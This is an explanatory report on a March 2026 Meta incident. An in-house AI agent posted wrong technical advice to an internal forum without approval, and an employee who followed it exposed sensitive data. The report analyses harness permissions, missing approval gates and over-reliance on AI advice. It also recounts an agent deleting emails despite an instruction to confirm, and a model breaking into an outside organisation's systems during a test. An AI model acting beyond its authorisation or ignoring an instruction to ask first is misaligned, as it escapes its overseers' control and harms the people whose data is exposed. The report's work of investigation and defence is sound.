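# How a Meta AI agent posted to an internal forum without approval in March 2026

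## What happened at Meta in March 2026

In March 2026 an AI agent at Meta posted a reply to a technical question on an internal forum. The engineer using the agent had asked it to analyze the question and had not approved a reply. The advice was wrong, and an employee who followed it exposed sensitive company and user data for almost two hours to Meta staff who were not authorized to see it. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level, and says that nobody mishandled user data.

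Nearly everything publicly known about the incident comes from two news reports. The Information, a technology news outlet, broke the story in an article by Jyoti Mann that drew on internal Meta messages and an incident report. The Verge followed with statements from a Meta spokesperson, Tracy Clayton. Its article is also available in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, as *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). Most other coverage retells one or both of these reports, and some of it adds mistakes.

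### Terms

An *agent* is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can take actions, such as reading files or posting messages, as well as write. An ordinary chatbot only produces text. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system in which the model itself chooses which tool to use and then works from the result. In the paper's sense, a coding agent runs commands on a computer, and a personal assistant sends and deletes mail.

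The model acts on files and forums only through *tool calls*, each a structured request for one action, such as posting a particular text in a particular thread. The surrounding software, called the *harness*, supplies the model's tools, carries out or refuses each request, and applies any limits the operator has set.

One such limit is an *action permission*, a rule that an agent may take a given kind of action alone, only after approval, or never. Where the rule requires approval, the harness needs a *confirmation gate*, a point at which it stops the action until a person approves it. The software itself has to enforce this stop. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) is a case study of an agent that escalated its own privileges without authorization. A second agent had sent it a message to stand down from installing a tool. The agent acknowledged the message, but nothing in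 the system enforced it.

Reading a forum question and publishing an answer are separate tool calls, so a harness can allow the agent to read freely but require approval before it posts. This makes approval gates relevant to the events at Meta.

This report refers to two people whom the published accounts do not name. The *invoking engineer* is the Meta engineer who asked the agent to analyze the question. The *acting employee* is the person who carried out the agent's advice.

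Many technology companies grade their failures on a numbered severity (SEV) scale. Rootly's *What Are SEV Levels?* explains that the lowest number marks the most serious incident. The grade determines whom the company pages, how fast, and whether its leadership is told. Some companies start at SEV0 and others at SEV1, so SEV1 can be the top grade at one company and the second at another.

Meta seems to have changed its incident severity scale. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), which covers Facebook's data centers, describes three levels, from SEV3 at the lowest to SEV1 at the highest. A SEV1 then meant something like the outage of an entire Facebook product or a data center. The grade reflected the worst point an incident had reached, and engineers never lowered it during repairs. Since reports from 2026 describe SEV1 as the second-highest level, Meta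 must have added one above it, presumably SEV0. The older examples are outages and network faults, so they give little idea of how serious a data exposure must be to count as a SEV1.

hamy.xyz's *How Meta runs blameless Post-mortems at scale* describes an internal Meta tool in which staff log each SEV and later add a report on its root cause, impact and timeline. The most serious cases then go to recurring review meetings. The incident report that The Information saw was probably one of these reports. If so, Meta holds a fuller explanation than anything it has made public.

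### The events in order

A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. A Meta software engineer then used an in-house agent tool to analyze the question, according to the messages and incident report that The Information saw. Clayton told The Verge that the tool was "similar in nature to OpenClaw within a secure development environment". OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that had become popular earlier that year.

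After finishing its analysis, the agent posted a response in the forum with advice on the technical problem. According to leaked internal communications, it did so without the engineer's approval, and The Verge adds that only the engineer should have seen the reply. Meta also confirmed the unapproved post to Axios, which reported it in *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026).

Clayton told The Verge that a disclaimer in the post's footer indicated that it came from an automated bot, and that the employee's own reply in the thread showed that the employee knew this. Whether the label should have been enough of a warning is part of the dispute over fault.

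An employee then acted on the advice, which Clayton told The Verge was inaccurate. *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, The Decoder's summary of The Information's article, reports that this set off a chain reaction that made systems holding sensitive corporate and user data accessible to employees who were not authorized to use them. The Verge and The Decoder both report that the exposure lasted almost two hours. Meta classified the incident as SEV1 and had resolved the problem by the time The Verge published its article.

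Meta has described the consequences in several ways that are not equivalent. Clayton said that "no user data was mishandled", and a Meta spokesperson gave The Information the same words. The company told Axios that there was no evidence that any employee had accessed the data. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, reports that Meta also said nothing leaked outside the company.

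Meta's statement about mishandling covers only user data, though company data was exposed too. An employee could also have opened a user's record during those two hours, by accident or out of curiosity, without "mishandling" it in Meta's sense. The statement to Axios is broader, but the significance of a lack of evidence depends on the access logs and how carefully they were read, and Meta has described neither. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports a similar assurance from an unnamed source and remarks that the good outcome may have been luck. Nothing in the public record contradicts Meta, but nobody outside the company has been able to check.

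The incident took place in the week before the news broke, though no published account gives the exact day. The Information and The Verge both wrote that it happened "last week". The Verge's article was out by 19 March, when Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* quoted it. Counting back from reports of about Wednesday 18 March puts the incident around 9 to 15 March.

Two incident databases list 18 March instead. *Meta Internal AI Agent Reportedly Gave Advice That Allegedly Exposed Sensitive Data* (2026), entry 1471 in the AI Incident Database, gives 18 March as the incident date, but the one article attached to the entry opens by placing the events in the previous week. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, lists the same date in its incident monitor's entry, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*.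 In both cases, 18 March is probably the date of the news.

Slips like this are common in such catalogs. Wang and colleagues compared 253 records of agent incidents with the most detailed source available for each. They confirmed 168 without changes and corrected 76, usually for a wrong number, date or model name. Two others conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed.

### Where the accounts differ or stop

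The accounts differ on which employee acted. Engadget, Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) and OODA Loop's *Meta is having trouble with rogue AI agents* identify the person as the one who had asked the original question. The Verge refers only to "an employee" and Axios to "another employee". The Decoder refers to "a second employee", who could be the asker or someone else who came across the thread.

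The outlets that name the asker were all retelling The Information's story, directly or through another outlet, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The asker is still the likelier candidate, because that person had the problem the advice was supposed to solve. Clayton also mentions the employee's own reply in the thread, which fits someone who was already part of the conversation.

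It matters whether the person who acted on the advice was the one who had asked the question or a bystander. If it was the asker, the same thing might have happened if the engineer who invoked the agent had read the analysis, found it plausible and passed it on. A bystander would probably never have seen the advice unless somebody posted it where the whole forum could read it.

The invoking engineer's intentions are also unclear. Engadget writes that the engineer did not direct the agent to post. The Verge says that the reply was for the engineer alone, but that it is not clear whether the engineer planned to post an answer publicly. These accounts are compatible, since the engineer could have asked for an analysis intending to read it before deciding whether to share any of it. No statement from the engineer has appeared. The evidence therefore supports saying that the agent posted without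 approval, but not that it posted against the engineer's wishes.

Other issues contributed to the incident, but nobody has publicly identified them. According to Engadget, Meta's internal report included unspecified additional issues that led to the breach. Privacy Guides instead reports that an employee told The Information that other security issues had made the incident more severe. A missing check on the acting employee's change could have helped cause the breach, for example, and slow detection or overly broad access to the data could have made it worse, but the public record does not favor any of these possibilities. If Engadget's version is right, Meta's own investigators did not regard the agent's post and the employee's action as the whole explanation.

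The agent's advice has never been made public. The available description says only that the question was "technical" and the answer was inaccurate. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether the agent recommended a command, a configuration change or something else, or how easily a competent engineer could have spotted the error. The size of the exposure is also unclear. OODA Loop refers to massive amounts of data and Knowles to a large volume, while the opening of The Information's article says only that the data was sensitive. No figure has appeared for how many records were exposed or how many employees could have opened them.

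The published accounts do not name the model behind the agent or describe the tool's permissions, and they identify the tool only as "in-house". Meta's harness may have had a confirmation gate for forum posts that failed or that the agent got around. It may also have had no gate, or only an instruction to the model to ask first. The reports are consistent with all of these possibilities, which would need different fixes.

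### Errors in later coverage

The agent in the March incident was an in-house tool that The Information and Clayton both compared to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that does not belong to Meta. Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* likewise describes an in-house AI that was "likened to" the open-source one. Some secondary accounts wrongly identify the agent as OpenClaw, and the OECD's entry refers to "Meta's OpenClaw" in a passage marked as AI-generated. Attack of the Fanboy reported that a Meta executive had told a team they could be fired for installing OpenClaw on their regular work laptops.

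The March incident is easy to confuse with an earlier one that did involve OpenClaw. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety director in Meta's AI division, described on social media how an OpenClaw agent had deleted emails from her inbox after she told it to confirm before acting. Many reports of the March incident also mention this episode.

A person, not the agent, made the change that exposed the data. According to Meta, the agent neither changed nor bypassed any access control. Clayton told The Verge that it "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". Intelligibberish's *Meta's Rogue AI Agent Granted Engineers Access to Systems They Shouldn't See* (2026) makes a more consequential error by attributing the exposure to the agent in its headline, though its text describes a second employee who followed the agent's advice.

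This account rests heavily on the company's word, and Landymore observes that Meta might have reason to play the incident down out of embarrassment, or to play it up as a sign of how capable its AI is. Still, the known details fit Clayton's version. Summaries of The Information's article, which drew on internal documents, also report that an employee acted after the post and before the exposure, and no source has offered evidence that the agent made any technical change. Wang and colleagues found a starker case of a headline blaming software for a human act. A news story reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the loss to human error.

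Other retellings leave out part of what happened. Knowles's account traces the exposure to a routine query to an internal agent and omits the engineer who invoked the agent. Gidi Cohen, chief executive of the data-security firm Bonfy.AI, gives a similar version in Knowles's account, in which an engineer asked an agent for help, the agent produced a reasonable-looking plan, and the plan exposed the data. This version omits the unapproved post and makes the incident about bad advice and loose control of data, which is the problem that Cohen's company sells products to solve. Bad advice was part of what happened, but in every account that mentions both the person who asked the agent for help and the person who followed its answer, they were different people, and the advice passed from one to the other through a post that nobody had approved.

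### What Meta has said since

Meta's public statements about the incident date from March 2026. The company confirmed the incident to The Information and Axios, Clayton commented to The Verge, and Meta said the data had stayed inside the company. These statements covered what the agent did and whether harm followed, but not why it was able to post without approval, what the additional issues were, or what Meta changed afterwards. Searches up to early December 2026 found no later public account from Meta of the causes or any fixes.

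Meta was more open about another incident that year. On 5 August 2026 it disclosed that one of its models, Muse Spark 1.1, had reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and broken into an outside organization's systems. Two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledging that Meta had publicly shared its preliminary findings and asking for a time-stamped timeline and a description of any technical changes. The incident has no known connection to the one in March. It involved a misconfiguration by an outside evaluation partner, and Meta may have published its findings only because the model had broken into another organization's systems.

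Meta has also hired people to work on agent security. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* reports that three founders of the startup Virtue AI, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, were joining Meta's AI division with members of their team. The startup had built guardrails that operate while an agent runs, among other things. Axios saw an internal memo that referred to keeping "increasingly capable agents" safe and reliable. Axios does not mention the March incident, and no public information links the hiring to it.

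## How a request to analyze a question ended in a published reply

Meta has not explained how the agent came to post in a forum when an engineer had asked it for an analysis. The best public clue to the tool's design is Clayton's description of it as "similar in nature to OpenClaw within a secure development environment". OpenClaw's public documentation describes what an agent of this type can do, what it does by default, and when it has to wait for a person's approval. This narrows down how an unapproved post can happen, though it is not evidence of Meta's own settings.

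### What OpenClaw is

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that people run on their own devices. According to OpenClaw's introduction, an always-on program called the Gateway connects it to the chat services its owner already uses, such as Slack, WhatsApp and Telegram. The Gateway is the core of OpenClaw's harness because it passes each incoming message to a language model, along with a set of tools that the model uses until it has an answer.

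OpenClaw's *Groups* explains that on WhatsApp the agent uses its owner's account, so it can see and respond in the groups the owner belongs to. According to OpenClaw's security documentation from spring 2026, the agent can also run any command on the computer, read and write files, use network services, and, once the owner has connected a messaging account, message anyone.

Owners add to these powers with "skills", which work much like plugins. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Fortune (2026) that people could give OpenClaw more authority than they realize. Unlike an ordinary app, which acts when its user presses a button, OpenClaw picks its own skills and chains them together, so a small permissions mistake can quickly become serious.

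OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), in a version dated 10 March, probably the week of the incident, warns that its guidance assumes one trusted operator. The spring documentation does allow a company team to share an agent, provided that the agent handles only business and runs on a dedicated machine with its own accounts. It also cautions that everyone who can message a shared agent can steer it to use any permission it has. A forum open to much of a large company is very different from the single-operator setup that the guidance assumes.

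### How OpenClaw handles posts and approvals

By default, an OpenClaw agent acts on a group chat message only if the operator has put the group on a list of allowed groups, and someone in the group usually has to mention the agent by name. A separate setting determines where the answer goes.

An answer can reach the group in two ways. With automatic posting, the harness publishes the model's final text in the group. With tool-only posting, the final text stays private, and the group sees only what the model sends by calling a message tool.

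OpenClaw's default for posting replies in groups has changed during 2026. In a copy of its *Groups* page from early in the year, an agent mentioned in an allowed group replies there, and the page describes no setting for a private answer. A later version of the documentation lists tool-only posting as the default, and the current version lists automatic posting again.

With tool-only posting, weaker models can write a good answer as their final text without calling the tool to send it, so the group sees a typing indicator but no message. OpenClaw's *Configuration* has a troubleshooting entry for this problem and suggests returning to automatic posting as one fix. Users notice a missing answer at once, but an unwanted one may go unnoticed until it causes trouble, so complaints are likely to push the default toward publishing.

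OpenClaw's approval settings cover a different kind of action, the commands that the agent runs on a real computer. *Exec approvals*, in a copy for version 2026.3.22, describes the settings as a safety interlock. An operator can block all commands, allow only those on a list, or allow everything. The operator also chooses whether the harness asks a person for approval every time, only when a command is missing from the list, or never. The person sees the command and the folder it would run in, and can allow it once, allow it always, or deny it. If the harness cannot reach anyone, it denies the command unless the operator has chosen otherwise.

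It is unclear how strict these settings were by default when the incident happened. The March page gives an example configuration that blocks commands, and it does not present running without prompts as the normal state. The documentation shipped with version 2026.5.7 describes "YOLO mode", in which commands run without approval, as the default until someone tightens it. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* defends this as a deliberate convenience for a single trusted operator. OpenClaw's later page on approvals also describes a middle setting, in which an automatic reviewer examines unlisted commands before any person does.

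These settings would have made little difference to a forum post, though, because they govern commands, not messages. OpenClaw's reference page for messages describes no approval step for sending, replying in a thread, editing, deleting or broadcasting to many recipients. An owner who required approval for every command could therefore still get no prompt before the agent replied to a colleague in public. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent with the message tool can by default also write to conversations and chat services other than the one where it received the request.

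OpenClaw added a more general confirmation gate just after the incident. Its 29 March release lets a plugin pause any tool call until the user approves it (Hex, 2026, *OpenClaw 2026.3.28*). For sensitive tools, OpenClaw's documentation suggests also hiding the tool from the model until the operator opts in. If Meta's agent resembled the early March version of OpenClaw, Meta's engineers would probably have had to build a gate for posts themselves.

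The remaining control is a written instruction. OpenClaw reads standing instructions from a text file called AGENTS.md, and the project supplies a template for it. An older version of the template let the agent read files and search the web freely but required it to ask before sending emails, tweets or public posts. The newer *AGENTS.md template* lets the agent freely do anything the user asked for, including sending messages and posts on the user's behalf. It is not clear when the wording changed.

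Under the older wording, an agent asked to analyze a question should have sought approval before replying in public. Under the newer wording, the outcome would depend on whether the model considered a reply part of the engineer's request. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the harness inserts the file into the model's context at every turn. With either wording, the rule is only text in that context, and the model may not follow it. Summer Yue's instruction to confirm before acting was also only text, and it did not save the emails in her inbox.

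### What the comparison leaves open

"Similar in nature" could mean that Meta adapted OpenClaw's code, or only that it built the same general type of product. Clayton was answering a reporter's questions about an embarrassing incident, and OpenClaw was a name that readers would know. Given the comparison, the tool probably worked on behalf of an individual employee, had access to internal communications, and could take several steps without supervision. The comparison does not show whether the tool posted answers automatically or whether the harness held posts for approval.

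The second half of the phrase is even vaguer. A secure development environment is usually some form of *sandbox*, an isolated space where a program can reach only the files, networks and machines that the operator has made available. If the agent runs a destructive command or picks up malicious code, the isolation should keep the damage from spreading outside the sandbox.

Isolating an agent does little to stop it from posting to a forum it can already read, as OpenClaw's own sample settings show. For agents in group chats, the project suggests a sandbox with no access to the owner's files and blocks the tools for running commands and handling files, but leaves the messaging tools on. The "hardened baseline" in the spring security documentation also denies all commands and keeps messaging. These settings are sensible for an assistant whose job is to chat, but they let an agent in a tightly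 secured environment post to a group without asking anyone.

OpenClaw's *Policy as code* treats the sandbox and the policy on tools as separate controls. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, also separates the sandbox from the rules that determine whether the agent asks before acting. To keep an agent from posting in a forum that it needs to read, the operator has to withhold the posting tool, give the agent a read-only login, or require each post to pass a check, and Clayton's statement mentions none of these measures.

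In this incident, the agent's output also left the secure environment as advice that a person read. Any containment measures Meta had built around the agent may still have worked as intended.

### The agents that Meta staff were using

Meta and other companies were wary of OpenClaw. A Meta executive warned a team about installing it on work laptops, according to a February 2026 Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. In January, Jason Grad, who runs a technology startup, had warned its 20 employees to keep the program, then named Clawdbot, off company hardware and away from work-linked accounts.

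The Wired passage describes a warning from one executive to one team about one class of machine. The warning may have reflected a company-wide rule, but no published source quotes such a rule. Later summaries made the restriction sound broader. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans*, an AI-generated entry, lists Meta among the companies that banned OpenClaw.

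Meta evidently objected to an unvetted outside program rather than to personal agents in general, because it was encouraging its staff to use agents of its own. In March The Wall Street Journal described two tools spreading inside the company. One is My Claw, a personal agent that runs on the employee's own computer. It can read chats, email and work files, and can contact other employees or their agents, according to CTech's *Zuckerberg turns to AI to run Meta more efficiently*. The other is Second Brain, which lets staff index project documents and ask questions about them. A Meta employee or team built it on Anthropic's Claude model.

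Ticong (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an AI Agent to Help Lead Meta*, adds that My Claw contacts colleagues on its user's behalf, and that Meta had an internal group where employees' agents talked to one another. A message from an agent in a shared space was therefore not unusual at Meta in March 2026. The Next Web's *Meta’s CEO is developing a personal AI assistant to handle executive duties* (2026) describes the tools as part of a wider push for output. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told investors in January that output per engineer had risen 30 percent since the start of 2025, mainly because of AI coding agents.

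No source identifies the agent in the incident as either tool. My Claw may seem the likelier of the two because its name resembles OpenClaw's and it could write to colleagues. But Ticong describes both tools and the incident in one article without connecting them, and an agent that runs on an employee's own computer does not obviously match a "secure development environment". Employees were also using Meta's internal message boards to share agents and tools they had built themselves, so the engineer may have used something that no newspaper has named.

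### An illustrative run, step by step

The following run is a reconstruction based on how such agents generally work. The order of the steps is standard, but the details at Meta may have differed.

The first possible cause is an *ambiguous request*. The engineer gave the agent a link to the colleague's question and a line of instruction. The Information and The Verge both use the word "analyze", but that is the reporters' summary, and nobody has published what the engineer typed. "Tell me what you think is going on here" would be a request for a private opinion, while "Can you take this one?" could easily mean that the agent should answer the colleague.

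Where the engineer made the request also matters. A request made in a private window would normally be answered there. If the engineer mentioned the agent in the thread, under the question, a tool with OpenClaw's early settings would have replied in the thread. The AI Incident Database's copy of The Verge's article describes the reply as intended only for the employee who requested it. That fits a private window somewhat better, but it would also fit a tool that is supposed to show its answer in the thread to only one person.

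To read the thread, the model next issues a tool call, and the harness fetches the posts and adds their text to the model's context. A connector for the workplace chat program Mattermost, for example, has one tool that retrieves a thread and another that posts to a channel (mcp-server-mattermost, *Message Tools*). An analysis needs only the first tool, but people tend to install the whole connector, which gives the agent both. The second possible cause is therefore *a write permission that the task did not need*.

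The Mattermost connector also labels its tools so that a harness can treat them differently. It marks the posting tool as one that writes but is not destructive, which is accurate because a new post deletes nothing. A harness that required approval only for destructive actions would let the agent post without approval.

The text of the thread can also make the model more likely to reply. A forum question is a request for help, often with a phrase such as "does anyone know". Once the question is in its context, the model has two requests, the engineer's and the colleague's, and the most direct way to satisfy the second is to answer it. OpenClaw's security documentation warns that anything an agent reads can carry instructions. The warning concerns attacks, and nothing suggests there was one at Meta, but a question asked in good faith could have a milder form of the same effect.

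The model then drafts its analysis. The draft is only text inside the harness, so nobody in the forum can see it yet. The error in the technical advice arose here or earlier, but it doesn't explain why the agent posted the draft.

The step after drafting determined whether the reply was published. The model can end its turn by returning the text, or it can call a tool that posts a reply. In a tool-only setup, returned text stays private, and the model must deliberately call the tool to post it. With automatic posting in a thread, the harness publishes the model's finished answer without a tool call. The third possible cause is *a default of replying in the thread*.

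The Verge wrote that the agent "independently" replied in public. That description fits two cases that look identical from the outside. The agent may have decided to post, which is how most readers will understand it, or it may have returned an analysis as asked and a setting sent it to the wrong place. In the second case, the error would belong to whoever configured the tool, and a better-behaved model would have produced the same post.

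The fourth possible cause is *an instruction to ask first that the model did not follow*. The model may have called a posting tool despite a standing rule like the one in OpenClaw's older template. This assumes that Meta had given the agent such an instruction, and no source reports one.

Meta has built other agents that avoid this choice. On its engineering blog, Meta describes an in-house agent that repairs slowdowns in the company's software. The agent gathers information with single-purpose tools, applies written guidance from experienced engineers, and produces a pull request, a proposed change to the code. It then sends the proposal to the author of the change that caused the slowdown for review. Code has a built-in review stage between draft and publication, and the agent stops there. A forum reply ordinarily has none, so the harness has to create one, for instance by showing the engineer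 the draft next to a button that posts it.

Before the harness carries out a posting call, it can check the call against the agent's permissions and wait for a person to approve it. The fifth possible cause is *a gate that was absent or switched off*. Meta may never have built a gate for posts, or may have built one only for commands, as OpenClaw had. The engineer, or whoever set up the tool, may have turned the prompts off to save time, or may have clicked "always allow" for an earlier post and so approved all later ones. A gate can also fail open, which means it lets a call through when it cannot reach anyone to approve it. OpenClaw denies commands in that case by default, but an operator can reverse that setting.

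Finally, the harness sends the post to the forum with a set of credentials. If they are the engineer's, the forum treats the post as the engineer's own and accepts it, because the engineer is allowed to post there. If the tool has its own account, the forum applies that account's permissions, which an administrator must have granted at some point.

Clayton's remark about a disclaimer in the footer is weak evidence about how the agent came to post. If the forum or the harness added that footer, somebody at Meta had planned for agents to post there, and the write permission was probably intentional. That would make it less likely that the agent improvised a way to post, as agents sometimes do. When the Bau Lab's agents needed email and had no tool for it, they installed and configured a mail program and began sending messages, without anyone telling them how. But the model could also have written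 the footer itself, or the tool could attach it to every answer, private or public.

### Records that would settle the cause

Each of the five causes would leave different traces in an ordinary set of logs and settings.

| Possible cause | Record to check | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Transcript of the session | The engineer's exact words, and whether they came from a private window or the thread |
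| Default of replying in the thread | Delivery setting and delivery log | The harness published the final text, with no call to a posting tool |
| Write permission the task did not need | The agent's tool list and the rights of its login | A posting tool, or write access to the forum, in a run that only required reading |
| Instruction to ask first not followed | Standing instructions and transcript | The instruction in the model's context, then a posting call without a question to the engineer |
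| Gate absent or switched off | Permission settings and approval log | No approval request before the post, or one that the software approved by itself |

OpenClaw keeps most of this information. It stores a transcript of every session on the owner's disk. One version of its documentation refers to a log field, "didSendViaMessagingTool", that records whether the model used the message tool. This distinguishes a reply sent by default from one the model decided to send. OpenClaw can also print the approval policy in force for commands after the harness has combined settings from different places. A tool that Meta built along similar lines would probably have equivalents, which Meta's investigators could have used to answer the question in an afternoon.

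Anyone investigating the post would need the settings in effect when the agent made it. OpenClaw applies changes to its message settings without a restart, and its defaults changed more than once within a few months, so a configuration file read a week later might show different settings.

Several causes could also have operated together. The write permission and the missing approval gate explain why the agent was able to post. Some form of both must have been present, because the agent did reach the forum and no check held the post back until the engineer approved it. The wording of the request, the default and the disregarded instruction could each explain why the agent posted on this occasion, but the public evidence gives almost no guidance on which of them applied. The Verge's remark that only the engineer should have seen the reply counts slightly against an openly worded request to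 answer the colleague, but it may reflect Meta's view of how the tool should work rather than what the engineer typed.

The phrase "without approval" is just as unclear. It could mean that the harness should have requested approval but did not, that the model did not follow an instruction to ask, or that the engineer expected to be consulted. Privacy Guides describes a post made "without confirmation from the employee", which could mean any of the same three things. Neither Meta's statements nor the published extracts from its internal documents include the transcript, the settings or the engineer's request.

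## How the reply led to exposed data, and who was at fault

The agent posted its reply to the forum without the engineer's approval, and the advice in the reply was wrong. Either error could have happened without the other, though coverage of the incident tends to treat them as one.

If the agent's advice had been correct, its unapproved post would have solved the colleague's problem, and nobody outside Meta would have heard about it. The exposure would probably still have happened if the engineer had posted the same wrong advice by hand.

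The two errors led to exposed data only after an employee acted on the wrong advice and the resulting change took effect in systems that held sensitive data. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, points out that the agent needed no privileged access, only a person who trusted its output.

### Six checks that could have broken the chain

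| Check | Error it addresses | Did Meta have it? | Would it probably have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's approval before posting | Unapproved post | Unknown | Yes against the post, doubtful against the wrong advice |
| Private draft | Unapproved post | Apparently intended | Yes against the post, somewhat better than a gate against the wrong advice |
| Label marking the reply as automated | Wrong advice | Yes | No |
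| Test by the acting employee | Wrong advice | No sign of one | Only if it covered who could see the data |
| Second person's review of the change | Wrong advice from any source | Unknown | Fairly likely, if the reviewer could see the effect |
| Automatic alarm | Neither, but it limits the harm | Unknown | It could have shortened the exposure |

An approval step would almost certainly have stopped an unwanted post, because the engineer only needed to know whether they wanted an answer in the forum. Judging the advice would have been harder, since a fluent wrong answer looks much like a right one, and the engineer's decision to have an agent analyze the question suggests that the answer was not obvious. If the engineer had skimmed the reply and approved it, the post would have been authorized but the advice would still have been wrong.

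With a private draft, only the engineer sees the answer, and they have to copy it into the thread to share it. Going by The Verge's account, this is how the tool should have behaved. A draft stops an unwanted post as reliably as a gate does. It doesn't force the engineer to test the advice, but it gives them more reason to, because people expect to be held responsible for an answer they paste under their own name.

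### Whether a label makes people more careful

Of the six checks, Meta is known to have had only the label. Clayton cited it as evidence that the employee was "fully aware that they were communicating with an automated bot". The statement is slightly ambiguous, because "the employee interacting with the system" could also mean the engineer who invoked the agent. But anyone who read the post to the end would have seen the label in the footer, so the employee who acted on the post probably did know that a bot wrote it. Recent experiments suggest that knowing this gives little protection.

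*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 UK adults chatted with a bot that argued for a policy. One group saw no disclosure, and a second saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. A third saw the label and the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose. Attitudes moved toward the bot's position by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with one, although 97.8 percent of the labeled group remembered seeing it. Disclosing the instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. The label alone probably failed to reduce the shift because at least 98 percent of every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI.

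A forum post is more like a fixed message than a chat, but the evidence on messages is similar. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that messages were about equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an expert AI model, labeled as written by a human policy expert, or left unlabeled. However, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made readers rate content as less accurate, though with limited broader effects. A reader may therefore doubt a labeled answer slightly more and still act on it.

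These experiments did not test technical instructions. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review studies that come closer, in which people use AI advice to get something done. They distinguish *skepticism* (recognizing that an answer may need checking), *verification* (checking it) and *reliance* (letting it affect a decision). Clayton's remark about awareness concerns skepticism at most. An employee could know that a bot wrote the post, suspect that it might be wrong, and still follow it without checking.

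In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. The standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and source citations helped by making answers easier to check. Explanations without sources could increase reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones.

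People sometimes follow bad advice even after a specific warning about it. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task. Most worked with an assistant manipulated to suggest MD5, which is insecure for this purpose. Of the developers warned that the recommendation was insecure, 32 percent still accepted a weak suggestion, often with confidence. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) cites the study as evidence that warnings do not overcome over-reliance. That seems a little too bleak, since about two thirds of the warned developers did not accept the weak suggestion. A footer that only identifies the author as a bot gives readers much less information than that warning gave the developers.

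### Whether people test AI advice before acting on it

In the experiment closest to the acting employee's situation, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, 2025) asked 15 people who didn't work in cybersecurity to imagine that a new employer had sent them a laptop and a chatbot to help them secure it. For the last two of five tasks, the researchers secretly switched the chatbot to a model trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or opening risky firewall ports. Participants followed the bad advice in 16 of 30 tasks.

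Some participants followed advice they distrusted. One who had no experience with firewalls carried out the instructions despite having "little confidence in their correctness". People mostly caught bad advice on familiar matters, such as whether to turn off a screen lock. They also trusted the chatbot more when its directions for finding a setting worked, although working directions don't show that changing the setting is wise.

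Both patterns could apply at Meta. If the employee who acted on the reply was also the one who had asked the question, they presumably didn't know enough to answer it themselves, and steps that worked as described could have reassured them. However, the participants in Lit and colleagues' study had little expertise and no internet access, so a Meta engineer was far better able to check the reply.

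Larger experiments show similar behavior on simpler tasks. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions, get advice on some of them, and then answer those again. In one experiment with 420 students, the final question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. After a conversation with the AI, 42 percent switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17 percent after a one-line hint without reasons. A forum reply that gives reasons offers more than the hint but less than a conversation.

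The AI's track record mattered only if participants learned after each question whether they had been right. With that feedback, an assistant that had been right four times in a row persuaded 67 percent of people to abandon their correct answer, compared with 21 percent for one that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

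Both results are worrying for a workplace. Employees come to trust an in-house agent that is usually right, which makes them more likely to believe its occasional errors. An employee who makes a faulty access change may also see no sign of the mistake, because the original problem disappears while the exposure occurs somewhere they are not looking.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave studied *cognitive surrender*, the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their 1,372 participants could consult an assistant while solving short reasoning puzzles, and the researchers varied whether its answers were right. Participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2 percent of the time and overruled it 19.7 percent of the time, according to Orland, in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language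 Models* (2026), which summarizes the study, notes that using the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer.

PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that incentives raised the rate at which people rejected faulty advice from 20 to 42 percent, still less than half. An engineer who changes a live system has more to lose than someone solving a puzzle and may check more often.

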